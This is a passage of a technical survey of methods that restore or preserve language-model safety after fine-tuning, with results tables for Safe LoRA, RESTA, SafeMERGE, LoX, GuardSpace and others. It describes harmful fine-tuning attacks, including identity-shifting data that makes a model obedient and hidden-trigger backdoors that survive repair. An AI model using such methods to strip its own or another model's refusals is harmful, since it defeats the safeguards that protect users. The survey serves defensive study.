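The results on PureBad fit this explanation well. When every adapter was projected, the models scored almost exactly as they had before fine-tuning, which is also what switching the adapters off would do. But because fine-tuning on PureBad adds nothing worth keeping, a perfect safety projection could have given similar results.

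The summary data provides a stricter test because a good repair must keep the new skill. But Safe LoRA left 57 of Llama 2's 64 adapters unchanged, and these may have been enough for summarising. In another experiment, Hsu and colleagues raised the share of harmful data to 50% and projected 34 adapters. The harmfulness score fell from 3.92 to 1.31, and summary quality was still 49.7%. The projected adapters may have kept useful changes, or the other 30 may have been enough for the task.

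Hsu and colleagues also found that V worked about equally well when they replaced the base model with an aligned model that had lost its refusals through harmful fine-tuning. They took this as evidence that the base model is a good enough reference. But they projected every adapter on PureBad, and if C nearly deletes an update, the choice of reference would make little difference in that case.

To test whether the directions of V matter, researchers could take the adapters that Safe LoRA selects and compare projecting each update with deleting it and with rescaling it to the size it would have after projection. If all three worked equally well, the directions of V would add nothing beyond choosing the adapters. No such comparison appears to have been published.

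Undoing a fine-tuning update also brings back the original model's faults. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) tested two aligned models before and after training them on three harmless tasks in a row. Mistral-7B-Instruct complied with 52% of harmful requests before this training, so restoring it fully would still leave it unsafe. Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with only 6%, but refused 72% of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. Fine-tuning raised Llama's compliance with harmful requests to 34% and lowered its refusals of the harmless ones to 12%, averaged over six task orders. A repair that works by reversing the update could therefore restore both kinds of refusal. Hsu and colleagues did not measure refusals of harmless requests.

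### CSULoRA: shrinking by degrees

*CSULoRA* (Closest Safe Update LoRA) avoids the scale problem by building true projectors from the alignment difference V. It takes enough of V's main output and input directions to cover 95% of V's energy, which gives a projector P for the output side and a projector Q for the input side. Multiplying V by 0.01 would leave both projectors unchanged.

The two projectors split an update into four blocks. The aligned block, PΔWQ, reads only from the main input directions and writes only to the main output directions. Two mixed blocks satisfy one of these conditions but not the other, and the last block satisfies neither. CSULoRA then looks for a new update X that stays close to the original while having less energy outside the aligned block. It minimises

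½‖X − ΔW‖² + ½Σ λ_b‖X_b‖²,

where the sum covers the three other blocks and λ_b is the penalty on block b. Because the blocks are perpendicular to each other, each can be solved separately. Setting the derivative for one block to zero gives X_b − ΔW_b + λ_bX_b = 0, and so

X_b = ΔW_b/(1 + λ_b).

The aligned block has no penalty and stays as it is. The other blocks shrink, but never to zero.

The method automatically sets the penalty for each block to λ_b = E_b/E_ref, where E_b is the block's energy and E_ref is the energy of the aligned block plus 5% of the total. A block that dominates the update therefore shrinks a lot, while a weak one hardly changes. The table gives worked examples for two invented updates, each with a total energy of 100.

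| Block | Energy, update A | Multiplied by | Energy, update B | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned on both sides | 50 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Aligned on the output side only | 20 | 0.73 | 18 | 0.28 |
| Aligned on the input side only | 20 | 0.73 | 10 | 0.41 |
| Aligned on neither side | 10 | 0.85 | 70 | 0.09 |

Update A keeps 89% of its size and update B only 24%. The penalty depends on how much energy a block has, not on how dangerous it is, so a small harmful change outside the alignment directions would be kept almost in full.

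CSULoRA's last step converts the corrected update back into an adapter of the original rank r. The update can have a rank of up to 2r because its blocks shrink by different amounts, so CSULoRA computes the update's singular value decomposition and keeps only the r components with the largest singular values. The aligned block is therefore guaranteed to stay exactly unchanged only before this step.

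The experiments used 19,000 instruction-following examples and 1,000 unsafe ones, with adapters of rank 16 on all four attention matrices. Utility in the table is average accuracy on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which a pattern search found no refusal. SPLoRA removes adapters chosen by a distance measure.

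| Method | Llama-3.2-3B utility | Llama-3.2-3B attack success | Gemma-3-4B utility | Gemma-3-4B attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 73.6% | 2.7% | 76.5% | 2.5% |
| LoRA | 83.0% | 60.6% | 84.4% | 48.9% |
| Safe LoRA | 80.9% | 62.1% | 85.1% | 4.0% |
| SPLoRA | 81.2% | 52.3% | 86.8% | 50.2% |
| CSULoRA | 79.2% | 1.7% | 85.8% | 1.4% |

Safe LoRA worked well on Gemma, but on Llama it lowered utility by two points without making the model safer. CSULoRA restored refusals in both models. It kept about 60% of Llama's gain in utility, and on Gemma its utility was slightly higher than ordinary LoRA's.

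The paper concludes that gradual shrinking is more reliable than hard projection, but the experiment doesn't isolate that difference. CSULoRA edits every adapter, whereas Safe LoRA edits only those below its threshold. The researchers left that threshold at the default of 0.5, and Safe LoRA might have done better on Llama with a higher one. The methods also build their subspaces differently, and CSULoRA uses both sides of the update. Each result comes from a single training run.

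The SPLoRA results show that removing adapters doesn't automatically restore safety. But SPLoRA chose its adapters by a different rule, so its results don't show what would happen if researchers deleted the ones that Safe LoRA projects. CSULoRA needs a similar control that shrinks the whole adapter evenly to the same final size. Without it, the benefit of using V's directions is unclear.

### Tests by other researchers

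*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed replication of Safe LoRA. Its own method blends the layers that fail the cosine test with those of a safety-tuned model. The replication used the official Safe LoRA code on four aligned models, with thresholds from 0.1 to 1. The training data was either school mathematics problems (GSM8K) or medical research questions (PubMedQA), with no harmful examples. The table shows what percentage of answers to one set of harmful requests a safety classifier flagged as unsafe. The last column, calculated from these figures, shows how much of the increase caused by fine-tuning Safe LoRA reversed, as a share of that increase.

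| Model and training data | Before fine-tuning | With LoRA | With Safe LoRA | Increase reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 5.0% | 27.8% | 10.2% | 77% |
| Llama-2-7B, PubMedQA | 5.0% | 12.5% | 10.7% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 11.3% | 28.3% | 15.1% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PubMedQA | 11.3% | 23.5% | 16.7% | 56% |
| Qwen-2-7B, GSM8K | 18.2% | 25.3% | 22.3% | 42% |
| Qwen-2-7B, PubMedQA | 18.2% | 26.0% | 19.5% | 83% |
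| Qwen-2.5-7B, GSM8K | 14.2% | 22.1% | 19.4% | 34% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, PubMedQA | 14.2% | 20.2% | 17.1% | 52% |

Safe LoRA helped in every case, but usually much less than in the original paper. It preserved the new skills well: accuracy on the training task fell by no more than 1.3 points for the Llama models and rose for the Qwen models, including by more than four points for Qwen-2 on mathematics. Djuhera and colleagues had a competing method to promote, but they also share an employer, IBM Research, with one of Safe LoRA's authors.

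For Qwen-2, they also tested whether the reference model matters by building the safety subspace once with the base model and once with a version trained on 500 safety examples. Safe LoRA projected mostly the same adapters either way, and the main difference was the scale of the threshold. Djuhera and colleagues add that an off-the-shelf instruction-tuned model is not sufficient, but they give no figures for this, and their main experiments pair such models with the corresponding base models.

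The threshold made more difference. A low one did little for safety, while raising it led Safe LoRA to project more adapters, which made the models safer but worse at the new task. A value that works for one model may not suit another. A threshold of 0.35 was enough to repair Llama 2 in the original study, but *CSULoRA* found that it selected very few adapters in its setting and gave almost the same results as ordinary LoRA. This may be because the cosine depends on how unevenly V spreads its energy over its directions, which can differ between models and between matrices. A user would therefore need to tune the threshold with safety tests, even though the method needs no safety data.

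Ordinary safety tests can also miss some of the damage. In their study of the fine-tuning lifecycle, Li and colleagues applied Safe LoRA to adapters that make a model comply with harmful requests only when a hidden trigger is present. They projected about half of the adapters in each model and measured compliance on 50 harmful requests.

| Model | Compliance with trigger, before Safe LoRA | After Safe LoRA |
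|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, base | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3B, base | 74% | 62% |
| Llama 3B, aligned | 80% | 70% |
| Qwen 4B, base | 62% | 36% |
| Qwen 4B, aligned | 8% | 0% |

Safe LoRA completely removed the trigger only from the aligned Qwen model, where the trigger had barely worked before the repair. The ten-point drop for the aligned Llama model amounts to five requests. Without the trigger, that model complied with 0% of the requests before the repair and 2% afterwards, so it would have appeared safe both times in a test that used only ordinary harmful requests.

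## Adding and merging weight differences to restore safety

Removing parts of a fine-tuning update can at best return a model to the safety it had before fine-tuning. Other methods add something to the weights, usually a weight difference obtained by training a model to be safer or less safe. These additions can repair damage that projection cannot, but adding too much can make the model refuse harmless requests or lose the skill it learned in fine-tuning.

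### Task vectors

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, subtracted a model's original weights from its weights after training on a task. They called the difference a task vector, τ, and applied it to a model with weights θ:

θ_new = θ + λτ.

"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" scales each task vector by a number λ, chosen using held-out data. A positive λ adds the skill and a negative one removes it. To make GPT-2 Large less toxic, the paper trained a copy on highly toxic comments and subtracted its task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text (lower is better) rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size in each layer changed neither figure, so the effect depended on the vector's direction as well as its size. Later safety studies rarely include this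 control.

Task vectors can also be added together, as θ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …, and *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing* (2025) analyses this form mathematically. In tests on image classifiers, a model made by adding two vectors kept 98.9% of the accuracy of the separate specialised models, and one made by adding eight kept 91.2%. Ilharco and colleagues found that vectors for different tasks were usually close to perpendicular and suggested that this limits interference. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) offers the related explanation that the combined model's internal features are roughly the sum of the separate models' features. These results concern ordinary skills, and a safety vector may not combine with them as easily.

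For safety, the formula becomes

θ_new = θ_finetuned + αs,

where s is a safety vector and α its strength. The alignment difference V could serve as s, but it reflects more than safety training. Many researchers therefore train an aligned model to comply with harmful requests and reverse the resulting update. Others give the model extra safety training and use that update.

### What addition can do that projection cannot

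The earlier toy model, in which fine-tuning raises the refusal threshold from 1 to 3, illustrates the difference. Suppose its layer has two weights, one for safety and one for a new task. In the aligned model they are (2, 0), so a harmful request produces a signal of 2. Fine-tuning adds (−0.5, 3) to them, and the new task also requires the higher threshold.

| Repair | Weights afterwards | Refuses harmful requests | Keeps the task |
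|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1.5, 3) | No | Yes |
| Keep only the safety part of the update | (1.5, 0) | No | No |
| Remove the safety part of the update | (2, 3) | No | Yes |
| Add 2 × (1, 0) | (3.5, 3) | Yes | Yes |

Projection can only keep or remove what the update contains, so it can't raise the signal above its original value of 2, but addition can. Lee and colleagues' layer-freezing experiments suggest that repairing real damage can require such an increase.

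The example also shows that too large an α makes the model refuse harmless requests. Some harmless requests sound dangerous, and one might produce half the signal of a harmful request. The aligned model answers it because a signal of 1 does not exceed the threshold of 1. After the repair, the signal is (1.5 + α)/2, which exceeds the threshold of 3 when α is above 4.5. Harmful requests need an α above 1.5, so the model treats both requests correctly only when α is between 1.5 and 4.5. A test with only harmful requests would reveal only the lower limit.

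### RESTA: subtracting harmful training

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) introduced RESTA (Restoring Safety through Task Arithmetic) in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*. They treat a fine-tuning update as a useful change plus an unwanted step away from safety, −λs, where s is a vector pointing toward safety. Adding αs to the fine-tuned weights leaves −(λ − α)s, which is zero when α equals λ. Since λ is unknown in practice, they used α = 0.5 throughout their main tests.

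RESTA computes the vector s by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers, then subtracting the resulting weights from the original ones. Adding s to a model therefore subtracts a task vector for compliance, much as Ilharco and colleagues subtracted one for toxicity.

The tests used models fine-tuned on five harmless datasets: the English, Chinese and Hindi versions of Alpaca, a coding dataset, and GSM8K. The table gives the average percentage of answers to harmful questions that GPT-4 judged unsafe.

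| Type of fine-tuning | Harmful questions | Original model | Fine-tuned | With RESTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | CatQA | 2.2% | 33.6% | 13.2% |
| LoRA | HarmfulQA | 1.5% | 18.2% | 5.9% |
| Full | CatQA | 2.2% | 22.2% | 4.7% |
| Full | HarmfulQA | 1.5% | 10.6% | 1.5% |

Scores on the new tasks fell by about 0.8 points on average with LoRA and hardly changed with full fine-tuning. The 100 questions used to build s came from CatQA, which makes the CatQA test less independent, but the results on HarmfulQA were also good. The vector transferred less well to Vietnamese, where the average unsafe rate of two LoRA models fell from 53.6% to 27.4%, compared with 10.2% for the original model.

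Bhardwaj and colleagues also tried DARE, which sets a random share of an update's entries to zero and scales up the rest to compensate. Applying it to the fine-tuning update before adding s lowered the unsafe rate on CatQA slightly further, to 12.2% with LoRA.

Other researchers found much larger costs. Djuhera and colleagues ran RESTA on four models as a baseline for SafeMERGE. They also tested a method based on Farn, Su and colleagues, in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, which merges a fine-tuned model with the model it started from. If the merge is a weighted average, it simply shrinks the update:

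(1 − w)θ_aligned + wθ_finetuned = θ_aligned + wΔW.

This makes it a useful comparison for measuring how much safety comes back from undoing part of the fine-tuning without a safety vector. Each cell below gives GSM8K accuracy, then the unsafe rate on DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | RESTA | Merged with original | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 22.7% / 5.0% | 27.4% / 27.8% | 24.9% / 7.5% | 25.9% / 9.5% | 27.0% / 7.5% |
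| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8% / 11.3% | 78.2% / 28.3% | 74.2% / 11.9% | 77.1% / 13.5% | 78.5% / 8.8% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 58.4% / 18.2% | 70.1% / 25.3% | 60.7% / 18.8% | 69.3% / 17.4% | 72.9% / 8.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.6% / 14.2% | 77.0% / 22.1% | 56.3% / 18.3% | 65.7% / 17.7% | 78.4% / 10.1% |

RESTA made every model safer, but it removed at least four-fifths of the gain in mathematics for all except Llama 2. Merging with the original model kept more of that gain in all four cases and was safer than RESTA for both Qwen models. In these tests, the safety vector added little to what shrinking the update could achieve. A smaller α might have preserved more of the gain, but it would probably have improved safety less.

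### SafeMERGE: adding safety only to selected layers

SafeMERGE needs a second adapter, ΔW_s, which Djuhera and colleagues trained on harmful requests paired with safe answers. They tried between 100 and 2,500 examples and kept the safest result. The method then applies Safe LoRA's cosine test to each layer of the fine-tuned adapter and replaces those below a threshold with a weighted average:

ΔW_merged = αΔW + (1 − α)ΔW_s.

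Here α is the share of the fine-tuned update that is kept, so a *smaller* value means more safety training. For Qwen-2, α was 0.7 and the threshold was 0.65. The method merged between 28 and 34 adapter layers per model, and the best thresholds were usually between 0.6 and 0.8.

On GSM8K and PubMedQA, six of the eight fine-tuned models had a lower unsafe rate after SafeMERGE than the original model had. Undoing the fine-tuning would not be expected to lower the rate below the original, so the safety adapter must have contributed something new. The models also kept nearly all of their accuracy gains from fine-tuning or improved on them.

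SafeInstr, the data-mixing defence from the Safe LoRA tests, also made both Qwen models safer than they were originally. On DirectHarm, SafeMERGE matched SafeInstr in one of eight cases and beat it in the other seven. The extra safety data therefore explains part of the improvement, and the merging may explain the rest.

It is less clear whether the cosine test finds the right layers, because Safe LoRA's formula doesn't measure how much of an update lies in the alignment subspace. Djuhera and colleagues compared the cosine test with choosing layers by Euclidean distance, which depends on the size of the change. On Llama-3.1, the distance rule gave an unsafe rate of 17.4% and reduced GSM8K accuracy to 42.1%. The original model scored 73.8% on GSM8K, so something in that merge did much more damage than undoing the fine-tuning would have. A fairer control would merge the same number of randomly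 chosen layers. Another would multiply the selected layers by α without adding the safety adapter, to separate the effect of shrinking those layers from the effect of adding the adapter.

In the same study, TIES, a merging method designed to reduce interference between updates, worked well for Llama 2 on GSM8K but failed on PubMedQA and for the other three models. A simple weighted average was more reliable.

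### LSSF: filtering the safety vector

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LSSF*, start from the idea that a safety vector also contains changes that harm general ability. Like RESTA, their method (Low-Rank Safety Subspace Fusion) reverses the update from harmful training, here on 500 examples. But it adds only the part of s that lies in a safety subspace built from activations:

θ_new = θ_finetuned + αPs, with P = UUᵀ.

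For each weight matrix, LSSF runs 128 harmful requests with safe refusals through the aligned model, standardises the matrix's outputs, and takes their leading left singular vectors as U. An entropy measure determines how many directions to keep, so the number can differ between matrices. The full method also gives the strongest directions more weight. Wei and colleagues used a similar method to find directions whose deletion broke refusals, but LSSF uses the directions to restore safety.

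The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned to classify news articles and questions and to answer medical questions. Each cell gives the task score, followed by the refusal rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions. The medical score is BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference answer.

| Model and task | Fine-tuned | RESTA | LSSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, news | 0.91 / 9% | 0.92 / 99% | 0.92 / 100% |
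| Qwen2.5, questions | 0.68 / 20% | 0.63 / 94% | 0.68 / 100% |
| Qwen2.5, medical | 0.44 / 21% | 0.34 / 99% | 0.42 / 99% |
| Llama-3.1, news | 0.86 / 4% | 0.69 / 51% | 0.85 / 100% |
| Llama-3.1, questions | 0.63 / 4% | 0.25 / 33% | 0.64 / 100% |
| Llama-3.1, medical | 0.44 / 11% | 0.18 / 91% | 0.42 / 99% |

RESTA worked well on Qwen for news but badly damaged Llama on all three tasks, so the same kind of safety vector can interfere with one model far more than with another.

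To test the filtering more directly, Zhou and colleagues gave Llama-3.1 extra safety training, which raised its refusal rate on AdvBench from 87% to 98% but lowered its score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, from 81.7 to 35.0. When they added only the projected part of that update to the original model, it refused 98% of the harmful instructions and scored 81.9 on IFEval. This is good evidence that the full update included changes that hurt instruction following and were not needed for safety. But projection also makes the added vector smaller, so the result does not show that the choice of activation directions was the reason. Projecting onto a random subspace of the same rank, or shrinking the full vector to the same size, would test that.

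The near-perfect refusal rates are also a reason for caution. The repaired models refused more of AdvBench than the original Llama model, which refused 87%. They may also refuse more harmless requests that sound dangerous, but classification accuracy and overlap with medical answers would not detect this.

### Safe Delta: selecting and compensating

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Delta*, combine removal with addition. In outline, the repaired model is

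θ_new = θ_aligned + M ⊙ ΔW + c,

where M marks which entries of the update to keep, ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and c is a compensation vector. Safe Delta first estimates how much the update harms safety. It then selects entries so as to preserve as much of the new skill as possible while keeping the total safety loss within a limit. Finally, it adds c to offset the loss that remains.

This lets the amount of editing depend on the data, which matters to a company whose customers may upload anything from harmless examples to deliberate attacks. Lu and colleagues report that the method consistently preserved safety across four varied datasets without affecting what the models gained from benign data.

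IRR (Identify, Remove and Recalibrate), from Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024), has a similar structure. It removes entries it identifies as unsafe, using their direction relative to a safety vector, and then adjusts the ones it keeps. In both cases, a good overall result does not show that the removed entries caused the damage, because the adjustment alone might have restored refusals. Applying the adjustment to the complete update, without removing any entries, would separate the two effects.

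### LoX: adding safety before fine-tuning

All of these repairs require control over the fine-tuned model, which the developer loses after releasing the weights. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, therefore strengthen the aligned model before anyone fine-tunes it. Their method, Low-Rank Extrapolation, takes the top k output directions of the alignment difference V and extends V along them:

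W_LoX = W_base + V + αU_kU_kᵀV.

They chose k by adding only the top directions of V to the base model and finding the smallest number that restored its refusals. For Llama-2-7B, which they had aligned themselves using 65,600 examples of human preferences, that number was six. They set α to 1.25.

In the two-weight example, suppose that alignment created the whole safety weight of 2. LoX would raise it to 4.5, and fine-tuning would then lower it to 4, which still exceeds the new threshold of 3. But before fine-tuning, when the threshold is 1, the harmless request that sounds dangerous would produce a signal of 2.25, so the model would refuse it.

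The table shows the percentage of answers to 100 harmful requests that GPT-4o mini assigned the worst safety score. The last column gives the results for SafeInstr.

| Fine-tuning data | No defence | LoX | Safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Dolly | 52% | 7% | 0% |
| Alpaca | 32% | 9% | 4% |
| Identity shifting | 84% | 42% | 14% |
| PureBad | 63% | 9% | 57% |

Identity shifting uses ten examples to turn the model into an absolutely obedient agent. The LoX result for this attack is the average of three very different runs: 12%, 38% and 77%. LoX hardly affected later learning on GSM8K, where accuracy was 36.5% with it and 37.1% without it.

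The protection was weaker in other settings. On a Llama 2 model aligned with only 22,500 examples, LoX raised the success rate of the identity-shifting attack from 69% to 81%. On Mistral-7B aligned with the larger dataset, it lowered the attack success rate after Alpaca training from 69% to only 66%. Longer training at a higher learning rate also weakened the defence. The most helpful Dolly models then complied with 33% of harmful requests with LoX and 60% without it.

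Performance also suffered before fine-tuning. The Llama model's helpfulness score fell from 2.08 to 1.79 on a scale from 1 to 5. Its replies to harmful requests were sometimes just "No" or "None", and at α = 1.5 they became incoherent. Incoherent text can pass a safety test because it is not harmful. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) argues in its title for measuring safety and capability together.

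Perin and colleagues explain the damage from fine-tuning as an erosion of V's top directions. For the Llama model aligned with the most data, the ratio of the norm in the top ten directions to the total norm was 0.387 for V before GSM8K training and 0.218 for the combined change from the base model afterwards. But this ratio would also fall if fine-tuning left the safety component intact and added changes in other directions. The drop would occur if the total change grew to 1.78 times its original norm while the safety component stayed the same. The measurement therefore cannot show whether fine-tuning erased the safety component or only added other changes to it.

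### Testing for indiscriminate refusal

*SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library for comparing safety repairs on the same models with the same tests. The paper orders the methods by how much of the model they edit. Task arithmetic edits the whole model, LoX edits a subspace, SafeMERGE edits selected layers, and the narrowest methods edit single neurons or circuits. Narrower edits depend more on correctly identifying which parts of the model are responsible for safe behavior.

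Their main safety score is the average refusal rate on seven sets of requests, and they warn that it does not distinguish appropriate from indiscriminate refusal. They therefore separately score responses to harmless requests that sound alarming, counting each refusal as an error. The main results for RESTA, SafeMERGE, LSSF and LoX include no such score. This omission could hide a serious fault, because Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that some aligned models are too cautious even before fine-tuning. To compare two safety vectors fairly, researchers could adjust the strength of each until both models refuse the same share of harmless requests, then count the remaining harmful answers.

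## Restricting updates during training

Repairs after training start from an update that may already have damaged safety. A constraint during training pushes the model to learn the new task in a different way, so it could preserve safety with less loss of task performance. One option is to freeze some weights, but training can often still damage safety by changing the others. More flexible methods let the weights change but restrict the directions in which they move. Null-space projection, for example, can guarantee that fine-tuning won't change how a model responds to a chosen set of harmful prompts, but methods in practice only partly meet the conditions for this guarantee.

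### Null-space projection

Suppose researchers run an aligned model on harmful prompts that it refuses. At one layer, they record the input activation for every token and make these activations the columns of a matrix X. The fine-tuned layer computes Wx + ΔWx, so its output for all the recorded inputs stays the same if

ΔWX = 0.

This means that every row of ΔW must be perpendicular to every recorded activation. To find the directions that remain available, the researchers compute C = XXᵀ and its eigenvectors, the directions that C stretches without turning. The eigenvalue λ is the stretching factor. For an eigenvector q of length one,

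λ = qᵀXXᵀq = ‖Xᵀq‖²,

which is the total squared strength of the recorded activations along q. If λ is zero, no recorded activation has any component along q. With all such eigenvectors as the columns of a matrix Q, the projector P = QQᵀ satisfies PX = 0, and so

(ΔWP)X = ΔW(PX) = 0

for any update ΔW. With LoRA, the layer computes (W + BAP)x throughout training, and the condition holds whatever values B and A take.

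If the update is ΔW = [[3, 1], [0, 4]] and the recorded activations are (3, 0) and (4, 0), then C = diag(25, 0), P = diag(0, 1) and ΔWP = [[0, 1], [0, 4]]. The projected update adds nothing to the output for either recorded activation, but it adds (2, 8) for a harmless input of (1, 2), so the layer can still learn.

If every trained layer has its own projector, the guarantee extends to the whole model by induction over the layers. The first trained layer receives its original inputs because nothing before it has changed. Whenever a trained layer receives its original inputs, they are columns of its X, so ΔWx = 0 and the layer produces its original outputs. The operations between trained layers, such as normalisation, are fixed functions, so the next trained layer also receives its original inputs. The model's final output probabilities are therefore the same as before fine-tuning.

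The guarantee covers only the token positions that the researchers recorded. If they recorded prompts without answers, it fixes the probabilities for only the first token of the answer. After the model writes "I", for example, fine-tuning may still change the next word. Recording each prompt together with its refusal extends the guarantee to the whole refusal.

### What breaks the guarantee

Eigenvalues of exactly zero are rare. If 520 prompts have 20 tokens each, X has 10,400 columns, which is usually enough to fill all 4,096 dimensions of a layer's input. In the example, changing the activation (4, 0) to (4, 0.1) leaves C with no zero eigenvalue, and the only update that satisfies the condition is no update at all. Practical methods therefore need to count small eigenvalues as zero. The outputs for the recorded inputs can then change by up to

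‖ΔWPX‖_F ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂ √(Σλᵢ),

where ‖ΔW‖₂ is the update's largest singular value and the sum covers the directions left open to training. A higher threshold leaves more room for learning but weakens the protection. The bound also grows with the update, so long training or a high learning rate can weaken it too.

If one trained layer has no projector, its outputs for harmful prompts may change, and later layers then receive a changed input x′ instead of the original x. Their projectors cancel ΔWx but not ΔWx′, so the error spreads even through protected layers. Threshold errors spread in the same way. Springer and colleagues argue that fixed projections fail as training continues.

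Finally, the guarantee doesn't cover new prompts whose activations fall outside the span of X. In the example, the update would shift the output for a harmful prompt with activation (3, 0.5) by (0.5, 2). How well null-space projection works on new requests depends on whether different harmful prompts produce activations in similar directions, which only experiments can establish.

### GuardSpace: blocking known inputs

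GuardSpace, from Zhang and colleagues' *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, follows this derivation closely. It builds a projector for each layer from 520 harmful prompts and places it on the input side of the adapter. The paper defines the projector by eigenvalues of exactly zero, but with so many prompts, most layers would probably have few or none.

GuardSpace also changes the adapter's starting point. It computes the singular value decomposition of WC, which ranks the components of W by how strongly they act on harmful prompts. The 128 weakest components become the initial adapter, and the rest stay frozen.

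In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. Each cell shows task accuracy, then the percentage of answers to unseen harmful prompts that a classifier flagged as unsafe.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | Safe LoRA | GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 28.9% / 2.4% | 94.5% / 48.0% | 89.2% / 11.2% | 95.6% / 1.2% |
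| News topics (AGNEWS) | 64.7% / 2.4% | 84.3% / 17.6% | 81.2% / 5.6% | 85.6% / 2.4% |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 13.8% / 2.4% | 23.8% / 56.0% | 23.6% / 36.0% | 28.0% / 3.6% |

The accuracy comparison favours GuardSpace because its adapters had a rank of 128, compared with 8 for LoRA. An ablation on GSM8K gives a better estimate of how much the projector reduces accuracy. Without the projector, the unsafe rate was 52.0% and accuracy was 28.6%. Adding it removed nearly all the damage to safety and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. With the projector but an ordinary starting point, the unsafe rate was 5.2% and accuracy was 26.2%.

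The protection also held when 20% of the training examples were harmful, with an unsafe rate of 2.4%, compared with 60.0% for LoRA. The number of prompts used to build the projector mattered more. With 120 prompts, the unsafe rate was 24.8%, but with more than 220 it was between about 4% and 6%. Harmful prompts therefore seem to share enough input directions that a projector built from a few hundred of them can protect against many others.

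These directions may not be specific to harm. Harmful and harmless prompts probably share many strong input directions, and blocking those could limit fine-tuning in general. A projector built from 520 harmless prompts would test this. If it protected refusals equally well, the choice of harmful prompts would not explain the result. Zhang and colleagues also didn't measure refusals of harmless requests.

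### SaLoRA: blocking output directions

Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, put the projector on the output side. They ran about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers through the model, recorded each layer's outputs WX, and took the 32 strongest output directions as U. The adapter's update becomes

ΔW = (I − UUᵀ)BA.

The adapter can still change the output in every other direction, even on harmful prompts. If U = (1, 0)ᵀ and the unconstrained adapter would shift the output by (3, 4), SaLoRA shifts it by (0, 4). The condition ΔWX = 0 therefore doesn't hold, and later layers receive changed inputs.

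The main safety experiment used one epoch of training on Alpaca. For rank-16 adapters, the table gives the percentage of answers that a safety classifier flagged as unsafe. The test requests and the prompts used to build U both came from AdvBench but did not overlap.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 23.7% | 15.7% | 3.5% |
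| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.0% | 15.7% | 10.1% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4% | 11.7% | 8.5% | 2.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 47.8% | 82.5% | 63.0% | 31.7% |

Mistral became safer than it was originally. Preserving its safety directions would not alone explain this improvement. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning weakened other features, which made the safety features relatively stronger.

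In a separate test on commonsense questions, SaLoRA's average accuracy was 62.9%, compared with 59.2% for LoRA. But SaLoRA also uses the task data to choose a good starting point for its adapter. When it started the same way as LoRA, it was less accurate than LoRA. The projection therefore lowered accuracy, but the better starting point more than made up for the loss.

Other researchers found that SaLoRA gave much weaker protection when the training data included harmful examples. When Li and colleagues made 5% of the data harmful in their study of the fine-tuning lifecycle, the attack success rate was 94–96% with LoRA and 84–88% with SaLoRA. In the adversarial fine-tuning tests in *CSULoRA*, SaLoRA lowered the rate from 60.6% to 40.6% for one model, and the rate with SaLoRA was 54.6% for a second model. Zhang and colleagues left SaLoRA out of their comparison because it did worse than all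 the other methods.

SaLoRA may handle harmless data better than harmful data because it projects updates on the output side. Training on harmless data changes the model's response to harmful prompts only as a side effect, whereas training on harmful examples reinforces any change that makes the model comply. In a layer with 4,096 outputs, SaLoRA leaves 4,064 output directions open to such a change. By contrast, GuardSpace limits the response to known harmful inputs along every output direction. No experiment has isolated the effect of the projection side, because the two methods also use different data and starting points.

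### AsFT and the narrow safety basin

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, use no activations. They penalise the part of the update that lies outside the alignment difference V:

L = L_task + λ‖(I − Ĉ)ΔW‖²,

where L_task is the ordinary training loss, λ sets the strength of the penalty and Ĉ is the exact projector from Safe LoRA. A penalty is softer than a projection, because training can still move in a discouraged direction if this helps the task enough.

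The method is based on the idea of a safety basin. Earlier work had found that an aligned model stays safe under small random changes to its weights, but its safety drops sharply once the changes exceed a certain size. Yang and colleagues measured how far they could move a model along V, and along an update from harmful training, before it became unsafe. Llama 2 tolerated a relative change of 0.129 along V but only 0.010 along the harmful direction. The figures were 0.659 and 0.015 for Qwen-2, and 0.307 and 0.005 for Gemma-2. The harmful direction was almost perpendicular to V, with a cosine of about 0.0006. They concluded that the safe region is narrow and runs along V, so moving perpendicular to V is dangerous.

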